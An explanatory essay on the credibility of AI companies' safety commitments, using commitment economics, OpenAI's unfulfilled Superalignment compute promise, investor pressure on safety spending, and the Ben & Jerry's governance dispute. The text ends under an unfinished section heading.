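# Can AI companies bind themselves to safety commitments, and what does it do to their investors and their security spending?

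## What makes a company's promise binding

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made public promises about safety. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised a share of its computing power to safety research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and withdrew that promise in 2026. Several companies have told governments that they will test models before release and will guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. These companies also raise very large sums from investors, who may well gain when a company breaks such a promise, because testing delays products and security costs money.

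A company usually makes a safety commitment before the dangerous model exists, when caution requires little sacrifice and the promise helps it recruit researchers and reassure officials. It has to keep its word later, when caution requires a much larger sacrifice because the model is ready, a rival is about to launch and a funding round is open. A promise that survives this change is a credible commitment, meaning one that others have reason to believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Economists worked out most of the theory long before there were AI companies, while studying inflation, house sales and labour contracts.

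### Time inconsistency

The best plan to announce today is sometimes not the best plan to carry out later. Economists call this time inconsistency, and *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the standard treatment. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody live on a flood plain, and announces that it will build no dams or levees there. People would stay away if they believed the announcement. But they can work out that once houses stand on the plain, the government's best option will be to protect them, so they build houses and the government then builds levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if a government always followed that reasoning, inventors would have little reason to invent.

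In the two-period version of the argument, a policymaker who decides afresh in the second period takes what people did in the first as given. The best plan made in advance also accounts for how expectations of second-period policy affect people's behaviour in the first. The two policies coincide only if those expectations do not influence what people do in the first period, or if what they do then makes no difference to the outcome. Kydland and Prescott note that shortsightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker weighs the whole future correctly at every date. The problem is that no mechanism makes later decision-makers count the effect their choices had, through expectations, on people who acted earlier.

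The argument largely applies to AI companies. A researcher takes a job, or a legislature puts off a bill, partly because a company has promised to hold dangerous models back. By the time a dangerous model exists, they have already acted, so a company that reconsiders then has less reason to keep its promise, even if it made the promise sincerely. The analogy is looser in one respect, because the company will want to hire and sell again next year, so a reputation for keeping promises still has some value to it.

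### Tied hands and hostages

One remedy is to give up the freedom to change one's mind. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. A seller who knows this will not believe him if he simply says that $16,000 is his limit. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 really is the most he will pay.

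Schelling also noticed that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment therefore holds only if whoever can release the promiser refuses to do so. This is a serious problem for companies, because the people with that power are often directors whom investors elect, and those investors may profit from the release.

A company that can't make an enforceable bet may have to rely on its reputation to make a promise binding. Schelling argued that this requires outsiders to be able to see both the promise and the outcome. Visible loopholes weaken the promise, and so does any room for judgement about whether the triggering event has occurred. In his example, the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid declared in 1950 that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The plan was not believable because the agency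 had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A company's promise to spend "more" on safety has the same problem if it doesn't specify a baseline.

Schelling treated promises to a partner separately from threats to an opponent. The law matters for promises because corporations can be sued, and in his words "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract.

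Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, took up this cooperative side: commitments that support an exchange where threats would serve a conflict. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, listed the usual devices, among them disclosure, auditing, private procedures for settling disputes, and hostages. Without such supports, he argued, some transactions look too hazardous and never take place. (He also mentioned Mesopotamian tablets from about 1750 BC, on which rulers called down curses on themselves in case they broke a treaty, presumably because they had nothing better to offer.)

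A hostage, in this sense, is something valuable that the promiser loses by breaking the promise. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) models an employer who decides whether to pay for an employee's training, and an employee who then decides whether to stay or take another job. If the other job pays more, the employer expects the employee to leave and offers no training, although both would prefer that the employee be trained and stay. The employee can solve this problem by first posting a hostage, for instance by agreeing to repay the training costs if he quits early. If the hostage is worth more to him than the extra he would gain by leaving, he stays, and the employer can safely pay for the training. In the basic model, the hostage doesn't need to have any value to the employer.

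The basic model also implies that the employee would post a hostage of any size, since he never expects to lose it. Raub finds this implausible and describes a richer model that allows for accidents. An AI company might in principle place shares with an outside body that keeps them if the company drops a safeguard. But it would hesitate to stake much on a condition such as "no serious incident", because it could lose the shares through bad luck even if it acted in good faith.

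### Signals and cheap talk

Hostages can also serve as signals. A signal is an act or statement that shows outsiders something about a person or company because a different kind of person or company would lose too much by doing the same. In Raub's example, an employee who buys a house near the office gives himself more to lose by leaving, but he may also be showing that he expects no outside offer.

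The economist Michael Spence developed the idea for job markets, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) sets out his model. Employers cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. Spence assumes that schooling teaches nothing useful but takes productive people less effort, money or time. If employers pay more above a certain level of schooling, and only productive people find that level worth reaching, employers can tell the two groups apart. The signal fails if the effort, money or time required is too similar for both groups. It also fails if employers infer nothing from schooling, because then nobody gets it.

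As a hypothetical example, suppose a reputation for caution is worth $2bn in contracts to an AI company. Passing a demanding outside audit costs a careful company $1bn and a careless one $3bn, because the careless one must first rebuild its security. Only the careful company will take the audit, so customers can tell which company is careful. If the audit costs both companies $1bn, both will take it and customers can't tell them apart. The audit may still make both companies safer, but it would then be acting as a constraint, a rule that changes what a company can do or what an action costs it, whatever its leaders later prefer. A signal gives customers information about a company's current leaders, who may change their minds or leave.

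A statement is cheap talk if making it does not in itself leave the speaker worse off. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such statements can sometimes be believed but do not generally lead people to good outcomes. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024) notes that talk can inform when the speaker's and listener's interests partly align, but not when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. A company's general assurance that it takes safety seriously is close to the second case, since careful and careless companies alike want the public to believe it.

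CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in 2023 and sorted costly signals by when the sender pays. Public commitments to test models tie the sender's hands before an audience. Testing facilities are a sunk cost, paid at the start. Long-running verification, such as accounting for the use of chips in data centres, is paid for in instalments. Other costs are due up front but shrink over time. Instalment costs seem the most useful against time inconsistency, because the company has to keep paying after its circumstances change.

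### When a company keeps its word

Raub's condition assumes that a cheat always loses the hostage. Companies sometimes get away with it, so the condition needs a probability. Let G be the company's gain from breaking the promise, C the cost to it if outsiders find out, and q the chance that they do. A company that cares only about its expected gains and losses keeps the promise if

G ≤ q × C

If a company gains G = $5bn by breaking a promise and faces a penalty of C = $8bn with probability q = 0.5, the expected penalty is $4bn. That is less than the gain, so the company breaks the promise. These figures are invented, and no company has published real ones. If an auditor raises q to 0.9, the expected penalty rises to $7.2bn and the company keeps its promise. The expected penalty equals the gain when q = 0.625.

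So far the company has only two options, to comply or to cheat in secret. Most safety promises leave it another, which is to rewrite the promise openly and accept the reputational cost, R. The promise then binds only up to the smaller of the two amounts:

G ≤ min(q × C, R)

With R = $3bn, the company comes out $2bn ahead by rewriting, and the auditor makes no difference to that, having nothing to detect.

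| Situation (G = $5bn, C = $8bn) | Net gain from secret breach | Net gain from open rewriting | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5, rewriting impossible | +$1bn | – | Breaks the promise |
| q = 0.9, rewriting impossible | –$2.2bn | – | Keeps it |
| q = 0.9, R = $3bn | –$2.2bn | +$2bn | Rewrites it |
| q = 0.9, R = $6bn | –$2.2bn | –$1bn | Keeps it |

Time inconsistency arises because G, the gain from breaking the promise, can grow to exceed the penalties even if the penalties stay the same. If G had been only $1bn in the year the company made the promise, the promise would have held that year, even with no auditor and R at $3bn.

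The condition is crude. Nobody can measure R with any confidence, and C cannot exceed what the company has to lose, which may be very little for a firm near failure. Schelling made the same point about a contractor with no assets, whose promise to pay damages is worth nothing. The condition includes harm to the public only to the extent that courts, regulators or angry customers turn it into a cost for the company.

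### Who can hold a company to its word

The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive and usually approves major policies, so much depends on who chooses the board. In a few companies, a mission guardian has a say in that choice. A mission guardian is a person or body with legal power to overrule investors for the sake of the company's stated purpose. Shareholders can vote and sometimes sue, but G goes largely to them.

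Staff can resign, refuse work or speak publicly, and researchers whom rivals would gladly hire can do the company real damage by leaving. Staff have less power in court. Williamson points out that judges refuse to hear technical disputes between divisions of a firm, so the hierarchy is its own final court of appeal. If a company promises resources to its safety team and then gives them to the product team, the safety team will usually have to take its complaint to the executives who made the decision.

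Customers can write safety terms into contracts and sue if a company breaks them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, urges governments, which are also large customers, to use their purchasing to demand safe and secure AI. It also recommends mandatory disclosure of certain severe risks, support for AI insurance markets, and legislation that settles liability in advance. Such liability would raise C, and disclosure would raise q.

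A promise in a blog post is usually not a contract, but abandoning it may still have legal and other consequences. A reader commenting on the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, says a company could face a charge of deceptive advertising if it used the promise to sell a product, be liable to shareholders for misleading them if it is listed, and lose the trust of regulators and employees. The commenter, who reports experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, adds that large organisations find established teams and procedures hard to undo. The commenter cites no cases, so the comment is better evidence of how abandoning a promise could hurt a company than of how much.

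Some AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are public benefit corporations, a legal form that may be a weaker constraint than it first appears. Directors of these for-profit companies must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the company to name its public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. At least every two years, the company must also give stockholders a statement of its objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and its results. It need not publish this statement unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

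Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2m if that is less. For a company worth $100bn, listing lowers the threshold from $2bn to $2m. Under these provisions, the directors owe no duty to the people the company affects or to the intended beneficiaries of its purpose. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. This rule gives a board that gives up profit for safety good protection against its stockholders, but it can also protect a board that gives up safety for profit, so the company's legal form allows caution more than it requires it.

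### What a frontier safety framework contains

Many of AI companies' safety promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing models for dangerous abilities and on the safeguards those abilities require. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents.

A typical framework names the abilities that worry the company, such as substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each one, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and describes how the company will test for it. Security safeguards are meant to stop thieves from copying the weights, and deployment safeguards to stop users from getting dangerous help from the model. ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, includes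 both kinds. The framework may also specify who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, what happens if the safeguards are not ready, and how the company can amend the text. Some frameworks contain an escape clause, which releases the company from its commitments in stated circumstances, for example when a rival goes ahead without safeguards.

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, makes a good argument for this if-then design. It observes that companies can make sound commitments despite disagreement about the risks by tying those commitments to warning signs. It also asks companies to keep their plans for various situations separate from binding commitments, because the two are easily confused in a long policy document. Schelling's warning about discretion applies here. If the company writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, outsiders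 will struggle to tell a breach from a judgement call, so q falls. If the company can also amend the document on its own authority, it faces only R.

### Four questions for any promise

R depends on who can change the promise. If management can change it alone, R is little more than a few days of bad press. R is higher if changing the promise requires the consent of someone who does not profit from the change.

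C is what a company loses by breaking its promise. It may consist of damages, fines, lost contracts or departing staff, and it can be close to zero even when the promise is sincere.

People are more likely to notice a broken promise if it refers to something outsiders can observe, and if someone with access has both the duty and the freedom to report the breach. Schelling advised attaching a bargain to what people can see, even when that is not quite what they care about.

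A promise is harder to keep when rivals have not made it. A competitor that releases models without the same safeguards raises G, because caution now loses the company customers as well as time. It may also lower C and R, if customers and officials come to regard the safeguards as optional. AI Lab Watch suggests a conditional commitment for measures that would be costly and ineffective if only one company adopted them. The company promises to adopt such a measure once it has assurance that all the other leading developers will too, and explains what would count as assurance.

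## OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one and run it on "vast amounts of compute" (computing power). The team therefore needed chips at least as much as people, and OpenAI promised it chips in the same announcement.

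### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's announcement states the promise twice, in different words. At the top, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it added that this would happen "over the next four years" and that the purpose was to solve the alignment of superintelligence, a problem to which it expected many teams to contribute. Leike commented that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", omitting the limit to compute "secured to date".

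Those words matter a lot if a company keeps buying chips, because a fifth of what OpenAI held in July 2023 is a fixed quantity that becomes a smaller share of the total every year. The schedule was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team who said nobody ever explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

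Suppose a company can do 100 units of computing in the first year and doubles its capacity every year after that. The readings then give the team these amounts:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all computing power, as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| A fifth of the original amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
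| A twentieth of the original amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading, OpenAI promised fifteen times as much computing power as under the least generous. Under the last reading, nobody could have shown before the fourth year, which began in July 2026, that OpenAI had broken its promise. Unlike Schelling's Marshall Plan agency, OpenAI fixed a date for its baseline, but it didn't say how much computing power it had on that date.

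### What the team received

Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team never received a special allocation of computing power, only a share of the ordinary budget, which the company reset each quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. All the sources said that the team got nothing close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

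Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within days. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough standing to win arguments about its budget. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning.

Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. TIME reported that Leike had joined Anthropic by the end of the month.

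OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike publicly. They thanked him, said that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model, and described an approach based more on testing the models under development than on theory about later ones. Altman also acknowledged that "we have a lot more to do". In the passages that Kahn and TIME quote, neither man said how much computing power the team had received.

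Kahn's sources were anonymous, but there were several, and Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name, so it seems safe to conclude that OpenAI kept the team short of chips. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wider wording of the promise counts alignment work by any team towards the 20%, and only OpenAI could have calculated the total.

The people best placed to notice a breach also had reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company, and some of Kahn's sources feared losing theirs. Altman said that he had not known of the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it. In the earlier condition, the clause lowered q, the chance that outsiders find out about a breach. Managers also did not have to rewrite the promise openly, because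 they could let it lapse one quarterly budget at a time. OpenAI did lose staff over this, with at least six other safety researchers leaving in the same months as Leike and Sutskever.

### How investors can press for less safety spending

None of Kahn's sources described an investor asking OpenAI to cut the team's budget, but investors have several ways to influence such a decision without asking.

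The simplest way for investors to put pressure on a company they consider too cautious is to stay out of its next funding round or offer a lower price for the shares. Frontier AI companies raise money repeatedly. TIME noted in 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7bn in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, and would at some point need even more. An investor that also supplies the company's chips has additional leverage.

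Investors can also attach conditions to money they have already agreed to provide, for instance by paying in instalments as the company meets targets for revenue or product launches. These conditions can discourage testing even if the contract doesn't mention safety. For example, if $2bn depends on a launch by the end of June, delaying the launch until July for six more weeks of testing could cost the company that $2bn.

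Shareholders can also vote in board elections. This is a slow way to change how chips are allocated, but a chief executive who wants to keep the job will probably consider how shareholders might vote before deciding.

Staff who hold shares have some of the same interests as investors. An engineer with $2m in shares loses $200,000 if a delay takes 10% off the company's valuation. OpenAI's board put the company's valuation of more than $80bn at risk when it dismissed Altman, and TIME lists OpenAI staff with equity, along with Microsoft and venture capitalists, among those who pressed for his return. Employees can therefore be less reliable in holding a company to a safety promise than their power to resign would suggest.

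### Whether only profit maximisers can stay at the frontier

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that these pressures leave AI companies very little choice. In their view, even a company that cares mainly about safety has to stay at the frontier to study the most capable models, attract researchers and justify further investment. That takes computing power that only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, other large investors can pay for, and these backers expect a profit. A listed company such as Microsoft would be imprudent to spend billions on a model that its developer might hold back for reasons beyond legal liability. It might even breach its duty to its shareholders, since it could fund a less cautious developer instead. Hermle and Leicht argue that a developer that resists loses its backers and falls behind, and a more compliant one takes its place.

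The argument is about selection, so it doesn't assume that anyone is greedy or dishonest. Hermle and Leicht concluded that companies would drop their safety policies once these became inconvenient, and that public attention should go to legislation instead. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the prediction has held up well. Her review is from the Midas Project, which tracks changes to these policies. Her main example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 withdrew its promise to pause.

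Hermle and Leicht also cited Superalignment as evidence, and it fits one part of their argument particularly well. They accepted that much technical safety research pays for itself, because customers want reliable models. A profit-maximising company can then be expected to fund safety work that improves its next product and neglect work on systems that do not exist yet. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike described a shift in roughly that direction.

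The weaker part of the theory is the claim that investors leave no room for caution beyond what profit requires. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the critic Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed choices that had lost the company money or slowed it down, including strict filtering for biological risks, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included deals for $500bn of computing power and the withdrawn promise to pause. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices Amodei listed were substantial. Amodei conceded that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each of them. This makes the theory hard to test, because any expensive act of caution can be counted as a long-term investment in reputation. Both lists fit a more modest claim, that investors tolerate some caution,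 but less as it becomes more expensive.

### Why investors might want safety spending

Liability is one selfish reason for investors to pay for some safety work. Suppose, to use invented figures, that $100m of research would cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and that the disaster would cost the company $8bn and the public another $40bn. The company's expected saving would be $80m, so investors who care only about returns would reject the research, even though the expected saving to the company and the public together would be $480m. If courts made the company pay half of the public's losses, its expected saving would rise to $280m and the investors would want the research. Amodei, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants to keep this kind of liability but doesn't think it is enough without regulation.

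Recruitment is another reason. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is not a neutral source, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in. Still, an investor in OpenAI might have paid to avoid a loss like Leike's move to Anthropic.

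Investors may also object to delay more than to safety budgets. After Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600bn in market value in two days, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Traders feared lower spending on chips. Shares recovered after Amodei and Altman said their companies would not invest less, though enthusiasm for a new Meta product also helped. This evidence is indirect because the traders were worried about the AI companies' suppliers.

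Managers can cut long-term research without prompting. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former employees describe OpenAI moving resources from experimental work to ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and those outside the main language-model teams often got nothing or too little to test their ideas. Altman had declared a "code red" in December 2025, after a Google model overtook OpenAI's. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the employees' account and said that long-term research still used most of the company's computing power.

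Managers' own preferences are difficult to separate from investors' in a case like this, because a company valued at $500bn has to justify that price even if no investor presses it to. If Superalignment's shortage of computing power began in the team's first months, as one of Kahn's sources said, managers were already favouring other work before the crisis of November 2023, which suggests that investor pressure was not the only cause. In that case, protecting the company from its investors would not have been enough to protect the team, which also needed a claim on chips that executives could not refuse.

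### What companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI now performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

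Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The company also cautioned that some safety research depends more on people than on chips and that AI companies have no standard way of counting (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). A single week is also a small sample, since one large training run could change the share considerably.

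Five days earlier, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. The 6% doesn't confirm or refute this, because "efforts" would include salaries and policy work. In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw that month, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear, but gave investors no figure, as the Hindustan Times noted.

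Research computing is only part of what a company spends. Epoch AI, a research group, cites press reports that put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7bn, including $4.1bn for training models. If safety took 6% of that training bill, it would use about $250m, or 2.5% of all expenses, excluding salaries. This estimate is rough because it applies a share from one week in 2026 to the 2025 budget.

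OpenAI had begun to monitor its most capable models while they ran, and in August 2026 it reported that this added about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The figure is easily confused with OpenAI's old promise, but it refers to extra computing on top of the monitored runs, not to a share of the company's chips, budget or researchers, as Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains. It also varies a good deal with the type of work.

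*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* gives an outside estimate for Google DeepMind, based on publications. It uses a language model to sort the titles of publications from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic into safety and other work. The DeepMind data come from an index of papers and the rest from company websites, so the comparison between DeepMind and the other two is weak. A count of titles also gives little idea of how much computing power the research used, since a paper that took one laptop counts the same as one that took a thousand chips.

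| Figure | What counts as safety | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% (2023) | Work on aligning superintelligence | All computing power secured by July 2023 | Four years, no schedule |
| OpenAI's 20% (2026) | Monitoring of models as they run | Computing power used by the monitored runs | While monitoring continues |
| Anthropic's 6% (2026) | Safety work, except work that served capability equally | Computing power used for AI research | One week |

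OpenAI's promise of 20% could give safety researchers less computing power than Anthropic's 6%, because OpenAI's figure is a share of what it had in 2023 and Anthropic's is a share of its current research computing. For example, a company that had 10 units of computing power in July 2023 and has 100 today, 40 of them for research, would give safety researchers 2 units if it kept OpenAI's promise in full every year, and 2.4 units if it gave them 6% of its research computing.

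### A published minimum

A company could turn such a measurement into a commitment by publishing a minimum, for example 10% of research computing power in every quarter, or one safety researcher for every ten staff. Such a minimum is easy to state and easy for investors to price. If OpenAI had published one, refusing a "flex" request would have been a breach whenever it left the team below the minimum.

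A minimum number of staff would not have been enough, because Superalignment had about 25 people but too few chips. But a company can meet a minimum for computing power by running large, uninformative experiments while its best safety researchers leave.

Relabelling is a more serious problem. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company that falls short of its promise can count this work as safety research without adding any computing power. Anthropic's rule of counting work evenly balanced between safety and capability as capability work partly prevents this, but Anthropic still decides which work is evenly balanced.

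*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders might check how a company divides its computing power between capability research and other work. The method is meant to verify a slowdown in capability research, but verifying a minimum for safety would require much the same records. Each company would log every computing job with its owner, chips, code and data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs, and any job that improved capabilities at all would count as capability work, even if it also helped safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that were not classed as capability work, and an independent auditor would verify them.

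Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the attacks that worry them most and warn that it can happen without deceit. They think additional checks could hold the error to about 6%. In their illustrative disclosure, research without capability benefits uses 4% of all computing power. If the 6% is also a share of all computing power, the error could be larger than the amount that a minimum is supposed to protect.

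Anthropic has called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026), and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures. The public would have to trust those evaluators, because companies will not publish everything the evaluators see. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the speed of Anthropic's research, the company gave it sensitive internal data and then redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

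The direct expense of a modest minimum looks small. Raising the safety share of a $4.1bn training bill from 6% to 10% would cost about $164m, or 1.7% of Anthropic's reported expenses for 2025. The real cost could be much higher when chips are scarce, because the company cannot use the chips it gives to safety research to train its next model.

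## Directors who can overrule investors at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI

While OpenAI's safety team was running short of chips, the company was under the control of directors charged with guarding its mission, whom investors could neither choose nor dismiss. On paper, this was a strong protection. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that such a board can hurt both the investors and the mission, even though it looks like the natural remedy if investor pressure leads companies to break promises.

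Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, think guardians may do too much, harming investors and still bringing about the opposite of what they wanted. They call this outcome "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company where they think it first happened. The risk arises because investors cannot replace guardians, and nobody can reward them for good results when a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. Fried and Reiter also accept the more usual concern that guardians may do too little, because the company's need for money, partners and staff pushes it towards profit.

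They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trusts and foundations control other companies with less friction. Patagonia, the clothing company, has no outside investors. The trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, supports a school out of Hershey's profits, so its trustees want much the same thing as the other shareholders. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can end the guardians' trust. The evidence for double trouble therefore comes from two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

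### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326m, according to Legal Newsline's *Unilever faces class action over Ben & Jerry's Israel policy*. Customers knew the ice cream maker for its progressive campaigns, but by 1999 its shares had fallen to about half their peak. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an eleven-seat board with nine independent directors. These nine chose their own successors, and only the other independent directors could remove one of them.

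The agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept the financial and operational decisions and appointed the chief executive. The whole staff reported to the chief executive, so the board had no employees of its own to carry out its decisions.

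Unilever and the independent directors kept their conflicts private for twenty years, although the directors sometimes thought about suing. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, on which the local economy depended.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a licence since the late 1980s to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and in territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board resolved to end sales in those territories. The chief executive did not carry out the resolution and argued with the board for a year. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence, which ran until the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Fried and Reiter point out that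 Israeli law does not let a seller refuse to serve some areas of the country while serving the rest, so the only lawful way to leave the territories was probably to leave Israel altogether.

More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel. Fried and Reiter list New York, Florida, Texas, Illinois, Colorado and Arizona among the states that decided to sell their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. New York's fund alone held $111m. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) adds New Jersey and puts the total at almost $1bn.

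Zinger, whose licence the directors had wanted to end, sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, under Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors went to court to stop the transfer of ownership and failed.

Fried and Reiter call this the opposite of what the directors wanted, which is largely right but slightly too strong. A federal judge ruling on a suit by Unilever shareholders observed that Ben & Jerry's itself would no longer sell in Israel, because an independent business would do so (Schofield, 2023, *City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System v. Unilever*). The directors also won concessions in a settlement with Unilever, which promised $5m for human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose. Unilever later agreed to pay $2m a year for at least ten years for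 Palestinian almonds or to the farmers who grow them. In 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had not kept these promises.

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would spin off its ice cream brands, and completed the separation in December 2025. Fried and Reiter suspect Unilever did this partly to get away from the guardians. The new owner, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two company appointees.

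The former directors challenged these changes in court. The charitable foundation that Ben & Jerry's funds joined the case after Magnum stopped paying it (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum replied that it was committed to funding the foundation and that its changes complied with the merger agreement. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Ben Cohen, a co-founder, said that the company's "heart and soul" were at stake (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

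### How much the dispute cost Unilever

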